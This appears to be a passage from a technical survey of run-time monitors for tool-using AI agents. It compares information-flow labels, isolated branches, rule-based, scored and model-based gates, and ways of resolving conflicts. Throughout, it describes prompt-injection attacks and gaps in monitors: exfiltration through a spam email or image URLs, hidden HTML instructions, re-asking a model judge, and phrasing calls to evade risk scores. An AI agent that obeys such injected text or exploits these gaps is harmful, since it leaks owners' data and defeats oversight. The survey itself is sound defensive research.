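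In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) try to identify which inputs a model used, so that the monitor can drop the labels of the others. They examined model calls in open-source programs from 2,103 families of repositories and found that 12% to 14% of the inputs never reached the output. Most labels are therefore justified for a single call, but unnecessary ones can still build up over a long session.

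Sightline measures the model's attention, which determines how much it draws on each part of its input, and learns from annotated examples which attention patterns indicate that the model used an input. When Xu and colleagues set it to miss about 1% of the inputs that mattered, it removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of them, and no attack got past a policy that blocked untrusted calls with side effects. However, the 1% is an average that holds only if new calls resemble those used to set the threshold, and an attacker can deliberately write text to make them differ.

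Dividing the work among several agents can also slow label creep, because each agent has its own context. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this with tasks of 20 tool calls and no language model. They measured the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran in a context already marked as sensitive. This share fell when they used more agents, gave the sensitive tools to a few of them, or let agents communicate directly instead of through intermediaries. Direct communication also gives the monitor more links to watch. Even in the best arrangement, where agents exchanged only what the task required, labels spread to calls that introduced no sensitive data.

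### Isolating untrusted text and relaxing labels

APPA, a system by Kravchenko and colleagues, creates an isolated context only when the agent needs one. Suppose a support agent must read a public list of bug reports and then update an internal database. Reading the list directly would make the agent's context untrusted and block the update. Instead, the agent starts a child branch, a temporary copy of the session with the same label, and specifies in advance what the branch may return, such as a ticket number and a severity from a fixed list. The branch reads the reports, returns those values and is discarded, along with any injected instructions.

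The copied branch has to start with the parent's label, or an agent could open a branch to escape the restrictions on confidential data it had already read. The fixed format stops an attacker from returning instructions, but not from choosing a false value, such as "minor" for a serious bug. Whoever writes the policy must decide whether the main session may trust these values. Deleting the branch doesn't undo anything it did through a tool.

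Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. On 20 simulated corporate jobs, agents using APPA completed 88% to 90% of runs, depending on the model, and no attack succeeded in 600 runs. With the protections relaxed, agents completed 90% to 92.5%, but 30% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded. APPA therefore reduced completion only slightly on these jobs, far less than FIDES did on AgentDojo. When the researchers disabled the child branches for GPT-5.6 Luna, completion fell to 56.5%, and still no attacks succeeded.

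APPA also stopped every attack in 720 runs of a public benchmark, AgentThreatBench, and completed 64% to 77% of the tasks. Its failure to complete tasks was clearest on those that involve an agent's stored memory. With ordinary prompts, APPA completed 71 of 150 such runs across the three models, while a version of FIDES that the researchers configured completed all 150. That version left the path from memory to the user unchecked, and under harsher prompts it let through 103 of 150 memory attacks. FIDES also did badly on the corporate jobs, but its policies there didn't include rules that the jobs tested, such as the exact recipient of a document, so those results aren't an equal comparison of the two systems. All these runs reused 20 or 24 task designs, for which somebody had already written accurate policies.

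Some tasks remain impossible unless somebody relaxes a label, either through declassification, which lets more people read a piece of data, or through endorsement, which marks untrusted data as trusted. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that label creep can make agents unusable unless researchers find safe, automatic rules for relaxing labels. APPA lets a developer register a program that removes secrets from a document and gives the cleaned copy a less restrictive label. The program must remove every secret, because the monitor will no longer restrict any that remain in the copy.

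Prudentia can ask the user to endorse an email before the planner reads it. If the email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. But it also gives every sentence of the email the authority of a trusted instruction, including text hidden in the HTML that the user never saw. Prudentia does not offer declassification in the same way, because whether it is appropriate to share private data depends heavily on the situation. Instead, it asks the user to approve the particular call and leaves the data's label unchanged.

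## Rules, scores and models as judges of a pending call

Before a tool call takes effect, the monitor has to decide what to do with it, using capability records, data labels and session histories as evidence. It does this at the decision gate, where the decision can come from fixed rules, a learned risk score, a language model or some mixture of them.

### What the gate receives and returns

Suppose Email-Bot has opened a stranger's message, searched its owner's inbox and requested the sending tool. To judge the request properly, the monitor needs:

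- the call, in this case to the sending tool;
- its arguments, such as the recipient and the text;
- the history of the session, including which earlier outputs contributed to the text;
- the recorded facts about the tools, such as whether the sender can reach outside addresses;
- the policy for the task, including any approvals the owner has given.

*CoSA* describes CoSA-Guard, which checks pending actions using similar inputs. When an agent is about to send information out, change a stored record or run code, the guard makes two checks. The flow check tests whether the information in the call may go to this recipient for this purpose. The authorisation check tests whether an approval applies to this action and target. Each check can pass, fail or remain unresolved, and the call proceeds only if both pass. Otherwise the guard blocks the call, requests confirmation or reports an error.

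The three kinds of decider have different strengths:

| | Fixed rules | Learned risk score | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | The same facts give the same answer, and the rule explains it | The same input gives the same score, but the explanation is a set of weights | Answers can change with the wording of the prompt or between runs |
| Coverage | Situations for which somebody wrote a rule | Situations that resemble the training examples | Can interpret ordinary language and unforeseen situations |
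| Cost | Effort to write and maintain the rules, then almost nothing per call | Labelled examples for training, then almost nothing per call | A delay and a fee for every call |
| Openness to manipulation | An attacker has to find a gap in the rules or falsify the facts | An attacker can shape a call so that it scores low | An attacker may also be able to address the model in the text it reads |

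### Rules for single calls and for sequences

*ToolGuardian* writes its policy in Answer Set Programming, a logic language in which a solver works out what follows from a set of facts and rules. A simplified version of its rule against a database query followed by a GitHub update looks like this:

```
block(Workflow) :-
    before(Workflow, First, Second),
    reads(First, database_records),
    updates(Second, external_project),
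    not permitted_flow(Workflow).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and the commas mean "and". The monitor blocks a workflow that reads database records and later updates an external project, unless somebody has recorded an exception. If the monitor applies the rule one call at a time, the read has already run when the update arrives, so the monitor can only refuse the update.

A reviewer can read this rule and see exactly what it does. But the rule depends on the order of the calls, not their contents, so it also blocks an agent from closing an unrelated GitHub task after looking up a customer in the database. Data labels could make the rule more precise by showing whether the GitHub update contains anything from the database.

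ToolGuardian's researchers tested run-time decisions on 20 scenarios, of which 12 involved a single call and eight involved several steps. They implemented the policy as logic rules, as hand-written Python code and as a prompt for an open language model, gpt-oss-120b. All three received the same facts about the tools and judged all 20 scenarios correctly. The researchers then removed parts of the code and the prompt:

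| Version | Correct (of 20) | Permitted scenarios blocked | Forbidden scenarios allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic rules, full code or full prompt | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Code without composition rules | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| Code without composition rules and several other rules | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Model with a reduced prompt | 15 | 4 | 1 |

Without the composition rules, the code still judged all 12 single-call scenarios correctly but got four of the eight multi-step scenarios wrong. It still had the same facts about every tool, so better tool records would not have helped.

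With the reduced prompt, which left out the explicit run-time rules and the table of risky combinations, the model's accuracy fell to 75%, mostly because it became too cautious. The published scores imply that 14 scenarios were forbidden and six permitted, so the model wrongly blocked four of the six permitted scenarios, and a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 70%.

The perfect scores are weak evidence because the researchers wrote the scenarios and the rules together. They show that three implementations matched one specification on short workflows, but not whether the specification covers what agents do elsewhere. Someone who had never seen the rules might easily write a scenario that the rules don't cover.

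### What a risk score adds

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, July 2026) describes a monitor that combines rules with a learned score to examine an agent's plan before any of it runs. The plan lists each step the agent intends to take, with its arguments, required permissions, side effects and estimated cost. An agent that chooses one call at a time would give NEXUS a plan with a single step.

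Nine rules look for problems such as a missing permission, an irreversible action or an exceeded budget, and grade each violation from low to critical. An argument inspector searches for passwords, sensitive file paths and suspicious web addresses, and its findings count as violations too. The learned part is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a number between 0 and 1:

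ρ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + w₁φ₁ + … + w₉φ₉))

Here φ₁ to φ₉ are the plan's features: the number of steps, the numbers of file, database and network steps, the total cost, the variety of tools, and whether any step is irreversible, touches sensitive data or deletes something. Training sets the weights w₁ to w₉ and the constant b. Calibration then brings the score closer to the actual share of unsafe plans, so that ideally about 80% of plans with a score of 0.8 are unsafe.

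NEXUS then goes through these conditions in order and stops at the first that applies:

1. If there are two or more critical violations, it blocks the plan.
2. If there is one critical violation, it blocks the plan when ρ is at least 0.75 and otherwise asks the user.
3. If there is a high-severity violation, it asks the user.
4. If there is a medium-severity violation, it returns the plan to the agent for revision.
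5. If none of these applies, it asks the user when ρ is at least 0.70 and otherwise allows the plan.

The score therefore has little influence. When a plan has exactly one critical violation, the score determines whether the system blocks the plan or asks about it. The score can also make the system ask about a plan that the rules would have allowed, but it can't make the system allow a plan that has a violation of medium severity or worse.

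On the main test set of 128 artificial plans, the score correctly changed 35 decisions from "ask" to "block" and made no other changes. This raised the share of plans that received exactly the right response from 36.7% to 64.1%. The score did not improve detection, since NEXUS intervened in 97 of the 103 unsafe plans and one of the 25 safe ones with or without it. The benefit was 35 fewer questions for a user who might have clicked "yes" without reading them.

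The score caught only 38% of the unsafe plans when used alone with a threshold of 0.70. This partly reflects the choice of threshold, because other classifiers the researchers trained on similar features detected unsafe plans about as well as the rules did. But the training and test plans came from the same nine templates, which makes learning look easier than it would be with real agents. The training and test sets also together contain all 428 plans, so the 63 plans used to choose the thresholds must overlap with one of those sets.

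NEXUS did less well on material that its own templates had not produced. R-Judge is a public benchmark of recorded agent sessions labelled safe or unsafe. On 564 of these, 86% of the sessions that NEXUS flagged were unsafe, and it caught 86% of the unsafe ones. It caught seven more unsafe sessions than the rules alone, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.077).

On AgentHarm, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones, only 51% of NEXUS's flags were correct. Random flagging would do about as well, since half the requests were harmful. The paired requests often use the same tools, and NEXUS received only the list of tools, without the wording of the request.

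In a test with 100 prompt injections and 100 matched controls, NEXUS caught every attack and raised one false alarm. The rules alone also caught every attack, without the false alarm. In each case, the injection had already led to a plan with an openly dangerous step, so the test did not cover attacks that disguise the step.

The researchers also stress-tested NEXUS on 200 plans written to avoid the vocabulary of the rules. NEXUS interfered with 16 of the 35 safe plans. It never returned a plan for revision, although that was the right response for 40 of the 200. The paper's tables give inconsistent figures for the share of unsafe plans that NEXUS allowed, 14% by one count and 21% by another.

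The most relevant test for combinations of tools used 120 multi-turn sessions. In one, the agent reads a sensitive file, summarises it in the next turn and sends the contents to an outside address in the third. The last call looks like a normal network request. When NEXUS judged each turn separately, it missed the critical turn in all 95 unsafe sessions. The researchers then added a running record of exposed data, accumulated permissions, repeated unsafe attempts and total cost. With this record, NEXUS caught all 95 and stopped none of the 25 legitimate sessions. The researchers wrote the test sessions themselves, so the perfect score may not carry over to real use. But the failures without the record show that nine rules and a risk score could not make up for the missing history.

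NEXUS is also fast. Its median decision took 0.205 milliseconds on one processor core, and 99% of decisions took less than half a millisecond. At that speed, NEXUS could check hundreds of calls without noticeably delaying the agent.

### A language model for unclear evidence

When Hossain and colleagues gave the same 200 stress-test plans to GPT-4o, it chose exactly the right response for 55.5% of them, compared with a reported 43.5% for NEXUS. It also distinguished safe plans from unsafe ones better (F1 score of 0.956 against 0.881). But each decision took about 1.2 seconds, which would add six minutes to a task with 300 calls. In ToolGuardian's test, the model used an average of 2,748 input tokens and 586 output tokens per decision, while the logic solver needed negligible resources by comparison.

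A model can interpret a sentence such as "Anna is happy for this to go to the agency", which a fixed rule is unlikely to cover, but the model can also misinterpret it. The agents in Xie and colleagues' experiments often treated another skill's favourable assessment as permission, and a model judging a pending call could make the same mistake. An attacker might deliberately write a sentence to cause it. ToolGuardian reduces this risk by giving its model structured facts instead of raw tool output, but those facts still have to be extracted correctly.

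CoSA-Guard uses fixed rules for explicit conditions and GPT-5 to interpret ambiguous natural-language evidence. Once the guard refuses an action, the refusal stands until trusted evidence changes, so an agent can't just repeat the request until GPT-5 approves it.

The researchers tested the guard in OpenClaw on 72 recruiting tasks with five models, using the skill pool to which they had added their attack skills. Violations fell from 235 of 360 runs (65.28%) to 24 (6.67%). This looks as if the guard stopped about nine violations in ten, but the breakdown of the guarded runs is less flattering:

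| Outcome with the guard | Runs |
|---|---|
| The guard blocked a risky action | 115 |
| A risky action got through and broke policy | 24 |
| The agent produced no effective risky action | 221 |

With the guard, only 139 runs produced a risky action, and the guard blocked it in 115 of them (82.7%). Without the guard, 235 runs broke policy, so at least that many must have included a risky action. If those 235 runs had each produced one again with the guard in place, and it had blocked the same proportion, about 41 runs would have broken policy instead of 24.

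The counts do not show why agents attempted fewer risky actions. A request for confirmation or an error from the guard may have ended some runs early. Some of the difference may also be due to chance, because the unguarded results come from the main experiment, in which each model ran each task only once.

The clearest example is Qwen3.6, whose violations fell from 40 of 72 runs to none with the guard. This is almost no evidence of how well the guard works, because the model produced no effective risky action in 70 of the 72 guarded runs. The guard blocked such an action in the other two.

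To measure how the guard affected legitimate work, the researchers ran matched control tasks that supplied the necessary authorisation. Agents completed 66.67% of these without the guard and 65.00% with it. The guard wrongly blocked at least one action in 12 of the 360 guarded runs (3.33%), all involving DeepSeek-V4 or MiniMax-M3. Those two models each completed six fewer tasks with the guard, while Qwen3.6 completed six more, which partly offset their losses in the average.

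The test covered only recruiting tasks in one harness, and the guard's designers had already studied how these attacks work. An attacker who knew about the guard might succeed more often.

### Letting a model write the rules

A model can also write rules in advance, which ordinary code then enforces. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) provides a policy language for such rules. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments and either allows or forbids matching calls. The monitor blocks any call that no rule allows. It can then end the run, ask the user or return a message suggesting an alternative.

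Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email:

1. The model writes a first policy from the user's request. It allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules that allow the agent to read mail and post to Slack. This widens the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model limits posting to that name. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically.
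4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The policy has no rule that allows the agent to send email, so the monitor blocks the call. The agent then posts the summary as planned.

The injected instruction might also cause the model to propose a rule that allows the email. To catch this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one would not. The new policy takes effect without approval only if there is no such call.

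The researchers have revised Progent since its first release in April 2025. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's protection depends on a model filtering malicious instructions out of tool results, but it appears to describe an earlier version without the solver check. The check addresses this objection if whoever approves the wider policies does so carefully.

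In tests with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. These tests approved every wider policy automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's check prevented nothing and the improvement came from the policies that the model wrote. With no updates, the first policy reduced the success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

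When a person reviewed Progent's first policy and every proposal to widen it, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones. Progent also adds less protection to newer models. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, 6.8% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without any defence and 0.5% with Progent.

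Each Progent rule examines only one call, so Progent does not solve the problem of combinations. If a task requires both a database query and a GitHub update, the policy has to allow both, and the rules do not stop the agent from copying the query's results into the update. The model could withdraw permission for the update after the query has run, and this change would take effect automatically because it narrows the policy. But that depends on the model detecting the danger, whereas ToolGuardian's sequence rule applies every time. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that use only the permissions the task needs, and this exclusion covers many of the conflicts that arise without an attacker.

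### What a fair test must report

The number of violations depends on what the agent attempts as well as on what the monitor stops:

violations ÷ runs = (runs with a risky action ÷ runs) × (violations ÷ runs with a risky action)

In the CoSA-Guard test, 38.6% of runs produced a risky action and 17.3% of those got past the guard, so 6.7% of all runs had a risky action that was not stopped. A test should report both factors, because an agent that rarely attempts risky actions can make a poor monitor look good. In the tasks that tested for data leaks, 52.5% of runs produced a risky action and 22.2% of those got past the guard. In the tasks that tested for unauthorised code, the figures were 22.5% and 14.8%. With the guard in place, leaks were more common than unauthorised code both because agents attempted them more often and because the guard missed a larger share of them.

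When risky actions are rare, most of the runs that CoSA-Guard interrupts could be harmless, even with a false-block rate of 3.33%. Suppose that one in every 100 runs at a company includes a risky action, and that CoSA-Guard performs as it did in its test. In 10,000 runs, it would block about 83 of the 100 risky ones and wrongly interrupt about 330 of the other 9,900, so about four out of five interrupted runs would be harmless.

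Asking the user also has drawbacks. Hossain and colleagues count a plan as detected if NEXUS does anything other than allow it, so a monitor that asked about every plan would count as detecting every unsafe one. On their stress test, NEXUS asked the user about 96 of the 200 plans according to the paper's text, but 121 according to one of its tables. Test results should list blocks and questions separately, and include how much work the agent completes when nobody answers.

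Every result also needs a comparison with a trivial monitor. Refusing everything would score 70% on ToolGuardian's scenarios. Flagging every request on AgentHarm would give an F1 score of 0.67, higher than NEXUS's 0.59. Evaluations should report results for single calls and sequences separately, because a monitor that is perfect on single calls can still be useless on sequences, as NEXUS's 95 missed sessions show.

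Different people should write the scenarios and the rules, and the scenario writers should include attackers who know how the monitor works. Runs with and without the monitor should use the same conditions and be repeated often enough to show how much the results vary by chance. Latency figures should include the slowest decisions as well as the median, since a monitor that sends unclear cases to a language model may be slow for the calls that matter even if it is quick for most.

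## What to do when a conflict is found

A resolution is the monitor's response to a conflict. The monitor can refuse, remove or change something, ask a person, or end the session. The best choice depends on what the agent has already read and done, because a monitor can turn off a tool during a job but can't unsend an email or undo the effect of a web page the model has already read.

### Refusing a new tool or call

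If a new tool would complete a forbidden set, the monitor can refuse to activate it. The active set stays the same, and the context changes only by a message notifying the model of the refusal. This causes little disruption at the start of a session, when the agent can still plan around the missing tool. But the monitor always refuses the last tool to be added, which may be the one the task needs most. If the owner only wants Email-Bot to send a birthday greeting, it makes more sense to keep the sender and drop the reader.

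The monitor can also activate the tool and refuse only particular calls. This lets the agent do more of its work, but a late refusal can leave a job half done. Suppose the calendar agent moves a meeting, and the monitor then refuses the note to colleagues because it mentions the medical appointment. The colleagues won't know that the meeting has moved. A monitor that can see the agent's whole plan could check the note before it allows the move.

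After a refusal, the agent usually tries something else. It might rewrite the note without the medical details, which is helpful, or it might look for another way to send the same text, such as a web request. Schneider pointed out in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a rule against sending messages works only if it covers every way of sending one, and that some of these may be hard to find. A monitor should therefore refuse the capability, not just the tool. It should also stop the run or ask a person after several refusals for the same reason.

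### Turning off a tool that is already active

When the task needs the new tool more than an old one, the monitor can turn off the old one, but whatever that tool has read stays in the context. Suppose Email-Bot has read the morning's mail and searched the inbox, and its owner now wants it to send a reply. The monitor could turn off the reader and the search, which are no longer needed, and turn on the sender. The active set would then look safe, but the spam and the private mail would still be in the context, and the last step of the theft needs only the sender.

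The same change can therefore prevent the theft or do nothing, depending on when the monitor makes it:

| What Email-Bot has read | What the monitor turns off | Can the theft still happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Reader and search | No, because no mail reaches the model |
| Nothing | Sender | No, because no mail can leave |
| The new mail, including the spam | Search | Partly, because the agent could still send the attacker the rest of the new mail |
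| The spam and the old mail | Reader and search | Yes |
| The spam and the old mail | Sender | No, if nothing else can carry data out |

Once Email-Bot has read both the spam and private mail, the monitor has to either stop it from sending email or clear its context. If the monitor blocks sending, Email-Bot can't reply to anybody for the rest of the session, but it can still write drafts for its owner to send.

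Removing a tool's definition from the prompt is also not enough, because earlier calls to the tool remain in the context and the model may still try to call it. The harness has to reject those calls. Turning off a tool doesn't undo what the agent did with it, so a forwarding rule that Email-Bot created would keep working.

### Meta's one-way switch

In Meta's example of a switch in mid-session, an agent browses the internet with A and C, then loses its ability to communicate and gains access to internal systems (B). The aim is to break the path from untrusted text (A) through private data (B) to a harmful action (C). If a malicious page is still in the context, the switch needs at least these conditions:

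- **C has to go before B arrives.** The monitor should finish or cancel any pending calls, turn off the outbound tools, and only then open the internal systems.
- **All of C has to go.** Meta's example mentions only communication, but C also includes changing state. A page from the browsing phase could instruct the agent to delete internal records, which needs no outbound tool. The agent should therefore have read-only access to the internal systems, or a person should approve every change.
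- **Nothing from the browsing phase can keep running.** A program or scheduled task that the agent started earlier could send data out later.
- **The agent's reply can't carry data out by itself.** If the application automatically loads images in a reply, the agent could put stolen data in an image's web address without calling any tool.
- **C can't return while the context survives.** This applies even if the harness has replaced the old messages with a summary, because the summary may contain private data or part of the malicious instruction.

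Because a session can give up C but not A or B, the same reasoning shows which other switches are possible:

| Current configuration | Property the task needs next | What the monitor must do first |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | B | Turn off C |
| B and C | A | Turn off C |
| A and B | C | Start a new session without the untrusted text or without the private data |

Every switch within a session therefore ends with A and B. If the task then requires action, the agent needs a person's approval or a fresh context.

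### Priority and the telephone network

Another option is to keep both tools and decide in advance which one takes priority when they clash. Telephone engineers have long experience with this in features, which are optional additions to the basic service, such as call forwarding. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, traces features to the 1960s, when computers began to control telephone switches. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), in *Feature interaction*, review research on clashes between features that developers built and tested separately.

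One example is a phone customer who has both call waiting and call forwarding when busy. If somebody calls while the customer is on the phone, call waiting should alert the customer and call forwarding should send the call elsewhere, so only one can work. Zave describes a system that gives each such feature a priority and applies only the highest-ranked one. The other feature does nothing, contrary to its description.

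A ranking works less well when the features belong to different people. In another of Calder and colleagues' examples, user A has a feature that blocks calls from A's phone to C. A calls B, whose phone is set to forward calls to C. The phone system has to override either A's block or B's forwarding, and neither person agreed that the other's feature should come first.

The right way to resolve a conflict can also depend on why people chose their settings. Zave imagines that Alice forwards her calls to Bob, who forwards his to Carol. If Bob is Alice's secretary and is working at Carol's phone, a call to Alice should go on to Carol's phone. But if Alice is borrowing Bob's office while he is on holiday, and Carol is Bob's secretary, the call should stop at Bob's phone. The features and their order are the same in both cases, so no fixed ranking of features gives the right result in both.

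Calder and colleagues describe several ways to resolve such clashes while a call is in progress:

- A feature manager, which is a program that observes and controls the call, can consult a table that shows which features clash and what to do about it.
- A manager without such a table can assume a clash whenever more than one feature tries to handle the same event. One system then tried out the possible responses, undid them and used a priority order to choose among them.
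- Programs that represent the features can negotiate. In one version, each gives its goals a score from 0 to 100, and the system carries out the action with the highest score.

The review found only two industrial implementations. Methods with advance information about the features gave the best results, but that information was often unavailable when different companies supplied them. An agent that loads plugins from many developers has the same problem. It can also rarely try out a response and then undo it. A harness can't recall a payment, for example, though it can restore a file from a copy.

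Priority rules suit agents best when two permitted tools make contradictory changes. When a customer changes address, for example, a rule could rank an address the customer supplied this week above an older one in the billing system. Both tools would remain active, and the monitor would discard the billing system's change. It should log the discarded value in case the ranking was wrong. An attacker can exploit a ranking by forging evidence, such as an email that appears to come from the customer.

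### When one rule permits and another forbids

When one security rule permits an action and another forbids it, the prohibition normally overrides the permission. For example, if one rule allows an agent to send email and another forbids it to send confidential data, the agent should not be allowed to email the data just because the first rule is more specific, more recent or higher on a list.

Microsoft's DSCC follows this principle. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* contrasts it with a majority vote, in which several permissive tools could outvote a strict one. Schneider defines the idea precisely for several monitors checking the same program. The combined monitor rejects any action that at least one of them would reject. The order of the monitors doesn't matter, and adding another can't make a forbidden action acceptable.

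Letting prohibitions override permissions protects against a carelessly broad permission, but it also enforces a carelessly broad prohibition. The email policy in DSCC's test catalogue set the boundary-protection control to deny, the strictest level, so it could not be combined with any other policy. Adding a permission would not help, because the prohibition would override it. Someone has to write the exception into the prohibition itself, for example by forbidding outside email except to addresses the owner has chosen.

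Some monitors instead use the first rule that matches, which works only if the strictest rules come first, as they do in NEXUS. If a general permission came first, the prohibitions below it would have no effect.

A prohibition should describe what must not happen instead of naming tools, as an example from email shows. *Feature-Aware Verification* (Apel, Speidel and colleagues, 2011) studies an email client with optional features. Suppose one person sends an encrypted message to another, whose client automatically forwards it to a third. If the second person's client doesn't have the third person's key, it forwards the message as plain text. Encryption and forwarding each work correctly alone, but together they expose the message.

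Under the rule that Apel and colleagues wrote for the encryption feature, a message that arrives encrypted must not leave unencrypted. The rule detected this conflict even though it doesn't mention forwarding. A monitor with a similar rule could catch a leak through a plugin that was unknown when the rule was written, as long as the monitor could detect the message leaving. Enforcing the rule means that some messages don't reach the third person, because secrecy overrides delivery.

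### Weakening both requirements

Resolving a conflict by priority or prohibition leaves one side's requirement completely unmet. In *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023) tried a compromise for drones. In their main example, turbulence drains the battery of a drone carrying a donated organ to a hospital. The delivery feature directs the drone towards the hospital, while the safe-landing feature directs it to the nearest land. The system detects a conflict because both commands affect the drone's next movement.

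If a drone delivering an organ runs low on battery, a priority rule would either give up the organ or risk a crash. Chu and colleagues' system instead looks for a way to relax the requirements slightly so that both features can continue. If the drone is required to land when its battery falls below 10%, the system might lower that threshold to 5%. Or it could slow the drone to save power, accept a later delivery and lower the threshold only to 8%.

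To calculate the compromise, the system needs a number for how well the drone meets each requirement, which the researchers call robustness. If the drone must fly at least 5 metres above the ground and is at 3 metres, its robustness is 3 − 5 = −2. Relaxing the requirement by i metres changes this to 3 − 5 + i, so the drone would comply if i were more than 2. The resolver then does the following:

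1. It uses a model of the drone and its surroundings to predict the results of possible actions.
2. It searches for actions and relaxations that satisfy both relaxed requirements, without exceeding limits that a person has set.
3. Among these, it chooses the one with the smallest total relaxation, Δ₁ + Δ₂, where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the increases in robustness that come from relaxing each requirement.
4. If there is no solution, it falls back on one of the original commands.

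One requirement might be in metres and the other in percent of battery, so the choice of scale can affect which one gives way.

Chu and colleagues tested this in a drone simulator. One set of tests used the delivery drone, and the other used a surveillance drone that had to avoid both the edge of its map and a pursuing drone. Each set had 25 random scenarios, which they ran twice with weakening and twice with priority. On average, weakening satisfied the two requirements better overall. In the delivery tests, both methods had negative average scores, which indicate a violation, but the violation was smaller with weakening.

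However, weakening did not give a stronger guarantee of the minimum requirements. The surveillance drone sometimes reached a position from which it could not avoid the boundary. The worst score for the boundary requirement was −22.26 with weakening and −46.26 when the other feature had priority. Chu and colleagues therefore recommend giving priority to critical functions, such as a car's emergency brake. Their calculation took 0.28 seconds on average, within the drone's half-second control cycle, but they expect it could take too long for more complex systems.

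An agent could use this method for goals it can partly meet. If one rule limits a research task to $5 and another requires 20 sources, a monitor could settle on $6 and 17 sources, within limits the owner has set. The method would work poorly for secrets, because sending salaries to two outsiders instead of ten is still a leak.

### Narrowing the action

A monitor can often keep a legitimate action and remove only the part that causes the conflict. In the calendar example, colleagues need to know that the meeting is now at three, but not why, so the monitor could cut the reason from the note and let the agent send the rest. For the executive summary that contained salary data, it could limit the recipients to people who are allowed to see the salaries. In both cases, the tools stay active and the agent completes a smaller version of the task.

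To fix a tool call by editing it, the monitor has to identify which part to remove. This is easy if the recipients are in a separate field, but much harder if the agent has worked a salary into a paragraph. A filter that searches for the exact figure would miss a phrase such as "about twice what her deputy earns". After editing a call, the monitor should check the result again and tell the agent what it changed. Otherwise the agent may report to its owner that everybody received the full summary.

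Narrowing can also apply to what the agent reads. Meta describes a hypothetical coding agent that works on a company's internal systems and can change them, so it has B and C. To limit A, the company filters everything that enters the agent's context by author. The filter will sometimes exclude harmless material, so Meta adds a process for people to review and release it. The agent can then work without constant approvals, but an insider or someone with a stolen account could still write text that passes the filter.

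### Asking a person

If a task needs A, B and C, or the monitor can't interpret the evidence, the monitor can pause the call and ask a person. The session stays unchanged until the person answers. The person may know things the labels don't record, such as whether a new address belongs to a client. But the task has to wait, which doesn't suit a process that runs in the background.

People also stop reading requests when they get too many, which is known as approval fatigue. Meta's warning about blind confirmation and Invariant Labs' remark about "Always Allow" are observations, not measurements. Progent's tests covered automatic approval and full review by a person, but not an ordinary user who reads less carefully as requests accumulate.

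The effect on security could be large. If a monitor asks about a share d of the dangerous actions and the person rejects a share r of those, the share that goes ahead is:

1 − d × r

Suppose a monitor catches 83% of dangerous actions, as CoSA-Guard did in its test, but asks a person about them instead of blocking them. If the person rejects only half of the dangerous actions it catches, nearly 60% of all dangerous actions go ahead. Asking about more calls might catch more dangerous actions, but the person could reject a smaller share of them if most of the extra questions are about harmless calls. A stricter monitor can therefore provide less protection when people decide what to block.

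It helps to ask a person for approval only when their answer could change the outcome. If a rule forbids an action even with approval, the monitor should refuse it. A useful request shows the actual recipient, the data the agent would send and where the agent got the address. The monitor should take these details from the tool call and the session record, because an injected instruction can influence the agent's description. An approval should cover only that action with those arguments, or the agent could change the recipient after the person has agreed.

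Meta is also studying whether other AI agents could do some of this supervision. These agents would not tire of the requests, but they could misread the evidence or follow an injected instruction themselves.

### Starting a fresh session

A fresh session starts without the old session's untrusted text or private data, so the agent can safely use a tool it previously had to give up. This suits work with natural stages, such as researching a trip and then booking it. Meta's hypothetical research assistant could do the research. It browses with A and C in a restricted sandbox, without the user's logged-in accounts, and receives little private information beyond the initial request. A separate session with access to the user's details could then make the booking.

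If the agent in the first session writes a summary for the second, the summary can carry an injected instruction. It is safer to pass only a few values in a fixed format, such as a flight number and a date, as with APPA's isolated branches. The second session can check these values with the airline, and the owner should confirm the choice of flight. Email-Bot could show its owner a numbered list of messages and start a new session with the owner's reply to one of them.

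The new session also loses everything useful in the old context, so the owner may have to explain the task again. Some tasks can't be split this way. Giving a stranger a detailed answer about the owner's private files requires reading both the question and the files and then sending a reply. Email-Bot can draft that reply, but a person should check it before it goes out.

### Revoking the whole session

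The most drastic response is to end the session and block all further tool calls, as DSCC does when restricted data is about to leave the organisation. This makes sense when the monitor has strong evidence of an attack, because an agent under an attacker's influence may try one tool after another. Ending the session also gives investigators a fixed record to examine.

Calder and colleagues report that many run-time methods for telephone systems also ended the call when features clashed. They found this reasonable because a single call costs very little and losing it at most annoys the people on the line. A more elaborate solution takes computing time and may confuse them anyway. Stopping an agent can do more harm, because its session may contain hours of work and it may have changed only half of a customer's records.

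Revocation also fails if the agent has already started something that continues without it, so the monitor should cancel the agent's access keys and scheduled tasks and stop any programs it left running. If a stranger's message can trigger revocation, an attacker could send one every morning to keep Email-Bot from ever finishing its summary. When a single suspicious message is the only evidence, isolating the message is better than ending the session.

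### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

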